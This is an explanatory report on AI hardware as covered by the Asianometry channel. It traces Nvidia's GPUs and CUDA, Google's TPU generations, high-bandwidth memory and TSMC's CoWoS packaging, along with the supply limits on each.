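# Asianometry's explainers on AI hardware: GPUs, TPUs, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

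## The channel and the parts of an AI computer

Asianometry is a YouTube channel and newsletter by Jon Y, a Californian living in Taipei, who researches, writes and narrates video essays on business, economics and history. Its best-known subject is semiconductors. Some of the essays explain AI hardware: accelerators, which are processors built to carry out many simple calculations at once; the memory that holds the data; and the packaging that joins the two. The Dwarkesh Podcast interviewed Jon Y in October 2024 and introduced Asianometry as "the world's best YouTube channel on semiconductors and business history".

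AI hardware has drawn attention well beyond the chip industry because AI depends on it heavily. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes specialized chips as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems, and reports that most major AI companies want more of them than they can buy.

### Jon Y and his method

Jon Y came to chips from outside the industry. In Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, he says he spent about ten years in Silicon Valley after college, mostly in marketing and advertising, including half a year trying and failing to become a programmer. After a rough time at one company, he freelanced for a year, then applied for jobs in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Taipei and Singapore. He took the best offer, which was in Taipei, and expected to stay six months.

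The channel opened in May 2017, according to vidIQ's *Asianometry YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). Jon Yu made the first videos for his mother, who had told him on a trip to Japan that she didn't really know what he was doing in Taiwan, he explains in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors*. He filmed sights such as a statue park in Daxi and narrated them for her. When he ran out of places to visit, he turned to essays on China and Taiwan, then to other countries after commenters complained that the channel should be called "Chinanometry". Living in Taiwan led him to semiconductors, since TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips that other companies design, is hard to overlook there. His father designs analog chips, and the two sometimes discuss the work.

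Jon Y usually approaches a technology through its history. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, he says that at first he cared less about the technologies than about how they came to exist. He might start with an article or blog post, then read scientific papers and finally textbooks, and he learns by seeing the same things come up repeatedly. Half of the terms in the history of extreme ultraviolet lithography (the most advanced way of printing patterns on a chip) made no sense to him at first, and it took several videos before he felt that he more or less understood the machine. He relies on Google Translate for Japanese papers, and finding the right search phrases is harder for him than translating. He often can't understand technical papers in Chinese, though many companies that present in Chinese use English slides.

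This kind of reading is reliable on who built what, when and why, because papers and company histories record those things. It is less reliable on manufacturing know-how, much of which companies never publish. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, told the same ChinaTalk interviewer that he didn't understand a textbook on chip measurement until an engineer explained it to him. Jon Y has had expert help too, and thanks Alex Sludds of MIT for assistance with a video on computing with light.

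Money also affects the choice of topics. YouTube pays in proportion to views, and Jon Y told ChinaTalk that he can only occasionally indulge himself with topics like the history of Taiwan's 7-Eleven stores. His list of ideas has hundreds of topics. He told Stratechery that his videos about Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, do less well now that everyone covers the company.

### The audience and the AI hardware videos

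The channel had 957,000 subscribers, 713 videos and 149.9 million views on 20 August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Asianometry YouTube channel analysis*. It had 823,000 subscribers in May 2025. Videos on subjects other than AI hardware drew most of that audience. The most-watched video, "Why the Soviet Computer Failed", has 4.1 million views. The rest of OutlierKit's list of the channel's biggest successes includes videos on the Soviet landings on Venus and the collapse of Compaq, but none on AI chips.

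The channel's videos have grown longer. Most of the 2022 and 2023 episodes in its podcast feed run between 13 and 24 minutes, and a few run over half an hour. The average video was about 22 minutes long in May 2025, and recent videos averaged 26 minutes by August 2026.

In January 2025 Jon Y joined Stratechery Plus, the subscription bundle of the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Stratechery announced that the videos would stay free, while transcripts and podcast versions would go to paying subscribers. In Asianometry's *An Interview with Stratechery; A New Start*, Jon Y gives the price of the bundle as $15 a month and promises each transcript on the day of its video. He had previously posted transcripts only sporadically. Supporters on Patreon could still pay for early access. Jon Y had built the channel alongside a full-time job, which he had already left, and he described Asianometry as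 officially his full-time work under the new arrangement. Without a subscription, newer essays are much harder to search and check, because only the videos are free.

Several titles deal directly with AI hardware or the supply of AI chips. The episode descriptions come from Asianometry's podcast feed, which often released the audio long after the video. Two of the other titles are among the videos that Hear This Idea drew on for its August 2023 interview, *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

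- "How Nvidia Won AI" (February 2022, 18 minutes) follows Nvidia's change from a maker of graphics cards into the owner of the dominant platform for AI.
- "Floorplanning a Better Chip with AI" (audio version June 2022, 13 minutes) covers Google's use of machine learning to arrange the parts of a chip.
- "AI's Hardware Problem" and "The Coming AI Chip Boom" (both by August 2023).
- "Running Neural Networks on Meshes of Light" (audio version July 2023, 14 minutes).
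- "The Special Memory Powering the AI Revolution" (13 minutes) is about high-bandwidth memory.
- "Why the Chips Get Hot" (9 March 2025, 18 minutes).
- "Silicon Valley Thinks TSMC is Braking the AI Boom" (by August 2026), which had 443,000 views that month.

### From design to server

Each of these videos covers one part of a long production chain. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) released in 2022 at about $34,000, is a convenient chip to follow through the chain, although newer chips have since overtaken it.

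Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design accelerators, and most of them leave the manufacturing to other companies. What goes into a chip depends on its intended use. In the Hear This Idea interview, Jon Y compares accelerators with phone chips. A phone chip has to be small, use little power and handle everything from photographs to ordinary programs. An accelerator sits in a data center with plenty of space and a large power supply, so its designers can concentrate on speed and on doing many calculations in parallel.

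The calculations are simple. A neural network consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how strongly each input affects each output. To compute one layer, the chip multiplies every input by its weights and adds up the results. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. The multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits can share the work. Jon Y compares such a chip to a Bitcoin miner, which also repeats one operation over and over. But an accelerator has to keep fetching weights from memory, while a miner needs very little stored data.

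Accelerators handle both training, which creates a model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, and inference, which runs the finished model. During inference, a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023, Jon Y expected inference to account for most of the demand for computing if AI products found hundreds of millions of customers.

A chip starts as silicon. Manufacturers melt it, dip in a seed crystal and draw out a long single crystal called a boule. This is called the Czochralski process. They slice the boule into wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. Some semiconductors carry current better than silicon, Jon Y told Stratechery, but silicon scales to mass production, and its oxide protects the transistors from contamination. Silicon carbide cannot easily be pulled from a melt this way.

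Specialist suppliers deliver the wafers to TSMC, which builds up the circuits layer by layer in a cycle that Jon Y breaks into a few steps:

1. Deposition puts a thin film of material on the wafer. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron supply many of the machines.
2. A coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, goes on top. JSR of Japan is a leading producer, and Jon Y credits Japanese companies with something close to a monopoly.
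3. Lithography projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.
4. Etching removes material that the photoresist leaves exposed, so that the pattern passes into the layer below. Lam Research is one of the large suppliers.

Jon Y counts growing silicon oxide as a form of deposition. That is good enough for an overview, though strictly the oxide forms from the wafer's own silicon and is not deposited on it.

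ASML gets most of the public attention, and Jon Y thinks lithography gets too much of it. He compares the machines to ovens in a kitchen, where the recipe and the cooks make the difference. The history he gave Asian Century Stocks supports this view, since Samsung adopted extreme ultraviolet lithography before TSMC, but TSMC still overtook it.

TSMC sells its manufacturing processes under names such as "5-nanometer" and "3-nanometer". The numbers once referred to real distances on the chip. They became marketing terms when the industry adopted the FinFET, a new transistor shape that in effect turned the transistor on its side, and now indicate only roughly how advanced a process is. One name can also cover several variants, because TSMC develops its newest processes with its largest customers and offers them more generally later.

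When the layers are complete, the wafer holds many copies of the design, and each copy cut from it is a die. TSMC does this stage of manufacturing for nearly all leading accelerators, whoever designed them. Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC and it now uses a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips made up about 6% of the 2025 total.

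The H100's main die is a logic chip, which does calculations. Memory chips, which store information, come from different companies. Most of a computer's working data is in a type of memory called DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor accessed through a single transistor. DRAM is dense and cheap, but it sits on separate chips, so data has to travel to the processor. SRAM is memory on the processor die itself and is much faster to reach, but each bit usually takes six transistors, so only a little fits.

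Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second, can therefore matter more than the speed of the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and its memory can deliver 2 trillion bytes a second. To produce one token for one user, the processor has to read every weight once, which takes 50 milliseconds, so it cannot exceed 20 tokens a second. A chip capable of a quadrillion operations a second can do the arithmetic for that token, about 200 billion operations, in a fifth of a millisecond, so it spends nearly all of the 50 milliseconds waiting for data. Operators reduce the waste by serving many users with each pass through the weights. Shorter numbers also help, because halving the length of each weight halves the data to be moved. The usual formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

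Moving data takes energy too. The host of Hear This Idea recalled from one of the videos that fetching data from outside the chip takes roughly 200 times as much energy as the calculation. Jon Y explained that signals lose power to the resistance of the wires, and that they lose more over longer distances. He saw memory as the main bottleneck for AI. He imagined a huge chip with half a wafer's worth of memory on it, enough for an entire model, but doubted that anyone could make it economically.

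The usual compromise is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of DRAM dies connected to the processor by a very wide link. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. A Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the widest in 25 years in the industry. That demand helped lift Micron's market value briefly above $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said companies that run data centers had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon, not electricity, Stratechery reported. Both shortages can be real, because an accelerator needs both memory and processor silicon.

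The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor die in a single package. Its method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that TSMC does most of the central step itself, although separate companies have traditionally handled packaging. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* attributes strong growth in CoWoS since 2023 to AI.

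Packaged chips then go into servers. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* describes the standard H100 server as having eight GPUs and two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Google also put eight of its fourth-generation TPUs, or tensor processing units, in each server, but installed them in larger units of 64 TPUs and 16 CPUs. An accelerator now draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so eight need about eight kilowatts, not counting cooling. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them from Nvidia. The power capacity of the world's AI data centers was by then comparable to New York State's peak demand.

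## Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPU

Nvidia adapted a chip it already sold for games, while Google designed one for neural networks from the start. Asianometry's *How Nvidia Won AI* (2022) covers Nvidia's side, starting with its victory over rival graphics card makers in the 1990s.

### From graphics cards to CUDA

To draw a 3D scene, a graphics card works out where the corners of thousands of triangles fall on the screen, then what color each pixel should be. Early cards did this with fixed circuits, so a game could change the settings but not supply its own calculations. Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in 2001, let programmers write short programs called shaders, which the card ran separately for each corner or pixel. A screen has around a million pixels, and the card can color most of them independently, so many small processors do the job better than one fast one.

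Scientists soon began using these processors, but they had to express their data as images and their equations as shading. Ian Buck's Brook project at Stanford spared them some of this work by extending the C programming language, and Buck then joined Nvidia. In November 2006 the company announced CUDA, its platform for running general programs on GPUs, together with the GeForce 8800 card. The programming tools followed in 2007. CUDA let scientists write code close to ordinary C without expressing their problems as graphics.

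The video's outline agrees with this record, though viewers corrected some details in the comments. One pointed out that the GeForce 256 came out in 1999, not 1996. Another complained that a chart with a cut-off axis exaggerated the gap between Nvidia's gaming and data center revenue. A more important comment pointed out that Nvidia first aimed CUDA at molecular and fluid dynamics, finance and medical imaging, and that AI came later. Jon Y agrees, and told Hear This Idea that nobody knew neural networks would become the big use for GPUs.

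The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an image recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes training it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half on each. In that year's ImageNet contest, their entry's top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, though people often attribute it to the one network on two cards. A single network had an error of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

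### Why neural networks suit a GPU

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and run two examples through it together. The examples are the rows of the first matrix, and the second matrix holds the weights:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

Each number in the answer combines one row with one column:

- 1×5 + 2×7 = 19
- 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- 3×5 + 4×7 = 43
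- 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

No line depends on the result of another, so a GPU can give each one to a separate thread, a small sequence of instructions with its own running total. The thread multiplies the first pair and adds the product to its total, then does the same with the second pair. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces almost 17 million such totals, enough to occupy every core on the chip.

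The threads share inputs, however. The four lines above use sixteen numbers, although the two matrices contain only eight. If every thread fetched its own copies, the chip would read each number twice here, and 4,096 times in the larger case. GPU programs avoid most of these repeated reads by copying small blocks of each matrix into memory on the chip, where a group of threads can share them. Choosing the blocks and timing the copies are difficult, and the best choice differs between chips.

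### CUDA's libraries and lock-in

Nvidia does much of that work for its customers. Its cuBLAS library contains tuned code for matrix multiplication, and cuDNN, released in 2014, does the same for common neural network layers. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a framework that calls these libraries for them. One line of PyTorch can therefore run code that specialists spent months tuning for a particular GPU. A rival chip needs competitively fast code for every operation a model uses, and a single slow or missing operation can hold up the whole model.

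The users matter as well. Students learn on Nvidia cards, employers hire people who know them, and much of the online advice about fixing errors assumes CUDA. Several commenters on the video remember Nvidia giving cards to research centers or sending engineers to help customers. These are anecdotes, but they fit the company's thinking. In an interview quoted in *From Jensen Huang*, chief executive Jensen Huang calls the installed base "the single most important part of an architecture" because developers want their software to reach many people.

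Jon Y made a similar argument in 2023, telling Hear This Idea that Nvidia's advantage came from adoption, which made CUDA "almost like Windows", rather than from simply having better hardware. He often heard that competitors would eventually break through, but said Nvidia seemed "okay for now".

The comparison with Windows explains why a better chip may not sell, but it is imperfect because Windows had hundreds of millions of users who could not rewrite their programs. A few companies that write their own software buy a large share of AI chips, and they spend billions of dollars on hardware. If another chip saves such a company 20%, it can afford many engineers to move its code. Most other developers work in PyTorch and rarely touch CUDA directly, so switching becomes much easier for them if a rival makes PyTorch run well on its chips.

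### The first TPU

Google had considered specialized chips since 2006, but the few programs that needed them could run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centers. But in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centers to handle speech recognition if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company set out to make an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had it running 15 months later. It kept buying GPUs for training.

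The TPU's main component is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbors at regular intervals. Engineers proposed the idea in the 1970s. To multiply the matrices from the GPU example, the array keeps the four weights fixed in a two-by-two grid, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 below. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while running totals move down. At each step, a cell multiplies the arriving input by its weight and adds the total from the cell above. The lower row starts one step later so that its inputs meet the correct totals.

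| Step | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The same four answers leave from the bottom of the grid. The grid read each input from memory only once. The 1, for example, met the 5 and then moved on to the 6. The unfinished totals never went back to memory. Half of the slots in the table are idle, but in practice hundreds of rows follow one another through the grid, which keeps it full except at the start and end.

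The first TPU's grid had 256 cells on each side, so each input took part in 256 multiplications. Norman Jouppi, the chip's lead architect, estimates that this design reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold (Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*). Each of the 65,536 cells could do two operations per cycle, and the chip ran at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak was about 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Control circuits took up only 2% of the die.

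Google compared the TPU with two chips from its data centers, Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel Haswell CPU, on six neural networks that represented 95% of its inference work. The TPU was about 13 times as fast as one K80 die on a simple average, and 15 times as fast when Jouppi and colleagues weighted the networks by actual use. Much of the gap came from response deadlines. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which prevented the GPU from collecting large batches of requests. Under that limit, a K80 die handled about 13,500 requests a second, while the TPU handled 225,000.

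Slow memory limited the TPU. To reach full speed, it needed to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of weights it fetched, but that same application required only 200, so it ran at 12.3 trillion operations a second, 13% of the peak. Google estimated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's performance. The comparison with the K80 favored the TPU, because Google ran the K80 without its speed-boosting mode and excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips, which lacked the error protection that Google's servers required. The results show that Google's gamble succeeded in 2015, but they don't show how the TPU would compare with later GPUs, since Nvidia began adding its own small matrix units, called tensor cores, in 2017.

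Jon Y cited Google's paper in his 2023 interview and correctly described the chip as mostly multipliers and accumulators, built for a specific workload. He spoke of "hundreds of millions" of operations each second, which is about right for one cell but far too low for the whole chip. The host of Hear This Idea recalled a video in which Jon Y attributed about 80% of a TPU's energy use to electrical connections, which a systolic array is meant to reduce. Jon Y also said that GPUs and TPUs are in some ways "not all that different", and tensor cores have made them more alike.

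### Eight generations

The second TPU, in 2017, could train models as well as run them. It used high-bandwidth memory, and direct links between TPUs let 256 of them work as one machine. Ironwood, the seventh generation, connects 9,216. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak performance of the full machine rose 3,600-fold in eight years. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old machine with 8-bit arithmetic on the new one. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the increase is about 1,800-fold.

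The basic layout of Google's 2017 chip survived a change in the kind of neural network Google mostly runs, although skeptics had warned that such a specialized chip would soon be out of date. Simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's neural network work in 2016, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, made up 74% in 2026. Both kinds of network depend on matrix multiplication, so the same basic layout works for both.

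In 2023 Jon Y thought it possible that training and inference would eventually need different chips, but he doubted that many companies had a use that justified "giving TSMC a billion dollars" to make them. Google had such a use, and in April 2026 it announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes both chips in detail. The 8t is about 25% faster than the 8i at 4-bit arithmetic. The 8i has a third more high-bandwidth memory and three times as much SRAM, because a model writing an answer constantly rereads its weights and its record of the conversation. The 8i also has a different network layout, in which crossing 1,024 chips takes at most seven hops, compared with up to 16 in the older layout. Google had made inference chips before, starting with the first TPU, but this was the first generation with a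 separate design for each job.

On 9 November Google also announced the 8tx, for work with confidential data, and the 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) reports that both will launch in 2027. In mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so Ironwood is the TPU customers can compare with Nvidia's chips today.

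### Has Nvidia won?

When the video came out in 2022, outside companies could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Google was selling the hardware itself to several firms. Google announced direct sales in April 2026 and made its first deliveries in the second quarter, according to *谷歌加速挑战英伟达* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms and universities.

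Anthropic is the most important of them. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and in April 2026 it added several gigawatts of future capacity. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates that Anthropic is buying roughly 400,000 of the chips and renting 600,000. Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027. Reports in late October said that OpenAI would buy them too, but neither company has confirmed it. Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배* (정, 2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

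Ibarra and colleagues also published the first independent inference tests of Ironwood, comparing it with Nvidia's B200 and B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens a second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
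| Average wait for the first token, same test as the row above | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 but was only 5% faster, so nearly all of its advantage comes from SemiAnalysis' estimate of what each chip costs to own and run. At most speeds, Nvidia's chips were faster when cost was ignored. Nvidia also led when its GPUs used 4-bit numbers, which lower quality somewhat, because Ironwood has no circuits for them. Nvidia's GB300 systems connect 72 GPUs and can use different chips to read a prompt and write the answer. They beat Ironwood by about 30% per dollar at moderate response times. Google's engineers helped tune the TPU software, and Google chose the model, so a buyer using another model could get a different result.

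The case that CUDA's hold is weakening rests largely on software. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device and so provides a way around CUDA that the Windows comparison leaves out. Previously, the popular programs for serving language models ran on TPUs through JAX, Google's own framework. Meta, where PyTorch began, now serves AI products on TPUs through TorchTPU, and most models need no rewriting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

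The opposing case concerns the layers below PyTorch. Code that runs on a TPU does not necessarily run fast, and Ibarra and colleagues describe hundreds of hours of engineering to prepare one model. Some models also fit the TPU's hardware poorly. Ironwood's grid is 256 cells wide, but the attention step in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss works with vectors of 64 numbers, so it can use at most a quarter of the grid. GPUs process smaller blocks and waste almost no capacity. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that CUDA was never really what protected Nvidia, because the largest gains come from designing model, software and chip together. DeepSeek, for example, shaped parts of its model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, which is why the model runs poorly on TPUs.

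New open models also tend to work on Nvidia hardware on release day, while TPU users may have to wait. iPhone in Canada's *Google Unveils 8th-Gen TPUs, Axion CPUs at Next ’26* (2026) notes that even Google rents out Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs alongside its own chips.

It was fair to say in 2022 that Nvidia had "won", and it still supplied about half of the AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. But how locked in customers are to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, now depends heavily on who they are. Anthropic and Meta can pay engineers to fit their models to a TPU, and at their scale even a small saving per token makes that work worthwhile. A university group that wants to try an unfamiliar design next week has much less reason to leave CUDA.

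## High-bandwidth memory, CoWoS packaging and wafer-scale chips

Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs organize their arithmetic differently, but on both, moving data often takes more time and energy than calculating with it. Jon Y discussed this problem in his Hear This Idea interview, which drew on his video "AI's Hardware Problem".

At the host's 200-to-1 energy ratio, a chip running a language model for one user spends more than 99% of the energy on fetching weights, because it does only one multiplication and addition with each weight it fetches. If it serves 200 users with each pass through the weights, fetching and arithmetic use about the same amount of energy. These figures are rough, because the real ratio depends on the chip, the length of the wires and the size of the numbers.

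The cost in time depends on memory bandwidth, as in the earlier example of a 100-billion-weight model. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights on Nvidia's H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, the limit for one user is:

- 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB a second = about 0.021 seconds per token
- 1 ÷ 0.021 = about 48 tokens a second

The real limit is lower, because for every token the chip also rereads the KV cache, its stored record of the conversation. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves 10 GB for the cache. If one long conversation fills those 10 GB, the chip must read 80 GB per token, and the limit falls to about 42 tokens a second.

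### How high-bandwidth memory works

Memory makers used to fit about 100 times as many bits into the same area every decade. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that they only doubled this density in the last decade. HBM puts more memory beside the processor by stacking the dies.

Asianometry's "The Special Memory Powering the AI Revolution" compares HBM with GDDR, the memory on gaming cards. In TwinMind's *The Special Memory Powering the AI Revolution*, a machine-made summary of the video, GDDR is a "thin but fast stream" and HBM a "slow moving but wide river". Both store bits in ordinary DRAM cells, but they send them to the processor differently:

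- One HBM3 stack: 1,024 lines × 6.4 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = 819 GB a second
- One GDDR6 chip: 32 lines × 16 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = 64 GB a second

Each GDDR6 line is two and a half times as fast as an HBM3 line, but an HBM3 stack has 32 times as many lines as a GDDR6 chip, so it would take 13 GDDR6 chips to match one stack's bandwidth. The H100 has five stacks, which could deliver about 4.1 TB a second at this speed, but Nvidia runs them more slowly. Naji writes in *Total Recall* that the newer HBM4 has 2,048 lines per stack and that each stack delivers more than 2 TB a second.

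Slower lines also use less energy per bit. The video cites AMD's figure of a 40% cut in memory power. But AMD helped develop the memory, and the figure dates from 2013, two years before the first HBM product went on sale.

Through-silicon vias (TSVs), tiny vertical holes filled with metal, connect the dies. Each die has thousands of them. TSVs are shorter than wires looped around the edges of the dies, so signals travel faster and lose less power. A base die at the bottom of the stack passes data to and from the processor.

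The holes take up space that could otherwise store data. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) find in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary computer memory, holds 85% more bits per square millimeter than its HBM3. An HBM3 wafer therefore holds about 54% as many bits as a DDR4 wafer, before counting losses from failed stacks. This is one reason demand for HBM leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

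### Why HBM is hard to make

To build a stack, a memory maker etches the via holes into each wafer, fills them with metal and grinds the wafer until the metal is exposed. It then bonds 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of the base die. The vias are about 40 micrometers apart, so the bonding machine must place each die to within a few micrometers or less. The thin dies also warp and crack easily.

Small failure rates compound with each added layer. If each bond works 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks do. Patel and colleagues give 87% for the 12-layer stack, which doesn't match their formula. These estimates are optimistic, because slight tilts that are harmless in a few layers can ruin a tall stack.

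Testing is also difficult. According to the video's summary, a manufacturer has to check more than 10,000 TSVs on each die, and a failed TSV is hard to repair. The stack must also deliver enough power to its top layers and get rid of heat, which DRAM tolerates badly. HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centers, according to Patel and colleagues.

A dispute in 2025 showed how few companies can supply the equipment. Hanmi, a Korean company, made nearly all the machines that bond HBM dies. When SK Hynix ordered machines from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. SK Hynix could not have continued production for long without them, and it placed a small order with Hanmi to restore the service.

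### From AMD's graphics cards to a huge market

AMD began working on HBM in 2007 or 2008, when its engineers were studying stacked dies and worried that graphics memory was using too much power. It announced a partnership with SK Hynix in 2011. Their first product, the Radeon R9 Fury graphics card, came out in 2015. SK Hynix made the memory, Taiwan's UMC made the interposer, and ASE, also Taiwanese, assembled and tested the package. According to TwinMind, the video treats building this supply chain as a bigger challenge than any single technical problem. That fits the history of CoWoS, which was later in short supply even though the method was well established.

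Micron entered the HBM market late because it stuck with a competing design, the hybrid memory cube, until 2018 (MacroPolo, 2024). The video puts Micron's share at 9% in mid-2023, against 53% for SK Hynix and 38% for Samsung.

The summary dates HBM2 to 2018 and HBM3 to 2020, but JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, first published the HBM2 standard in January 2016 and the HBM3 standard in January 2022. The summary's dates match later revisions of HBM2, so the video or the software that summarized it may have confused a revision with a new generation.

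The video's market forecast, from the research firm Mordor Intelligence, was much further off. It had HBM sales rising from $2 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2028. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, put the market at $16 billion in 2024 and expected four times that in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Micron wants a bigger slice of the $100 billion HBM market*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent about $20 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024, an increase about three times the size of the whole market Mordor forecast for 2028.

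A low forecast was easier to believe in 2023, when the memory business was in a slump. SK Hynix lost $2.2 billion in the second quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $62.1 billion across all its products (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

### How CoWoS joins the dies

HBM has to sit right beside the processor, and each stack needs more than 1,000 wires, too many for an ordinary circuit board or package. TSMC introduced CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) in the early 2010s to make connections this dense. The standard version has four main steps:

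1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, which have fine wiring on top and vertical vias running through them.
2. It places processor dies and HBM stacks on this wafer and joins them with microbumps, tiny dots of solder. This is the "chip on wafer" part.
3. It seals the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the vias show and cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.
4. TSMC or another packaging company mounts each assembly on a substrate, a stiff base with coarser wiring. Solder balls underneath connect it to the server's circuit board.

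A fault late in this process is expensive, because one bad connection can ruin a working processor and several working stacks of memory.

Packaging also gets around a limit on the size of a die. A lithography machine shines light through a mask to print one rectangle of the wafer, then moves on to the next. The largest rectangle it can print is 858 square millimeters (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*). The H100's die, at 814 square millimeters, is nearly that large. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs get past the limit by connecting two large dies in one package so that they work as a single GPU.

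The interposer has to extend under all of these parts, so it must be larger than the printing limit. Its wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so TSMC can join several exposures into one interposer. In 2016 TSMC's interposers were 1.5 times the limit and held four HBM stacks. By 2025 they were 3.3 times the limit and held eight, according to TechPowerUp.

Larger interposers use up packaging capacity faster. By area, a standard 300-millimeter wafer can hold at most 54 interposers of the 2016 size or 24 of the 2025 size. The real numbers are lower because rectangular interposers waste space at the wafer's round edge. TSMC therefore had to process more than twice as many wafers to package the same number of chips, while demand for those chips was soaring.

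### Shortages of packaging and memory

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) called CoWoS the main limit on accelerator supply. TSMC planned to more than double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024, then announced that it would keep expanding it by more than 60% a year until at least 2026. *TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity* (2024) calculates that this would more than quadruple the 2023 level. These figures are based on TSMC's plans, not on measured output in 2026.

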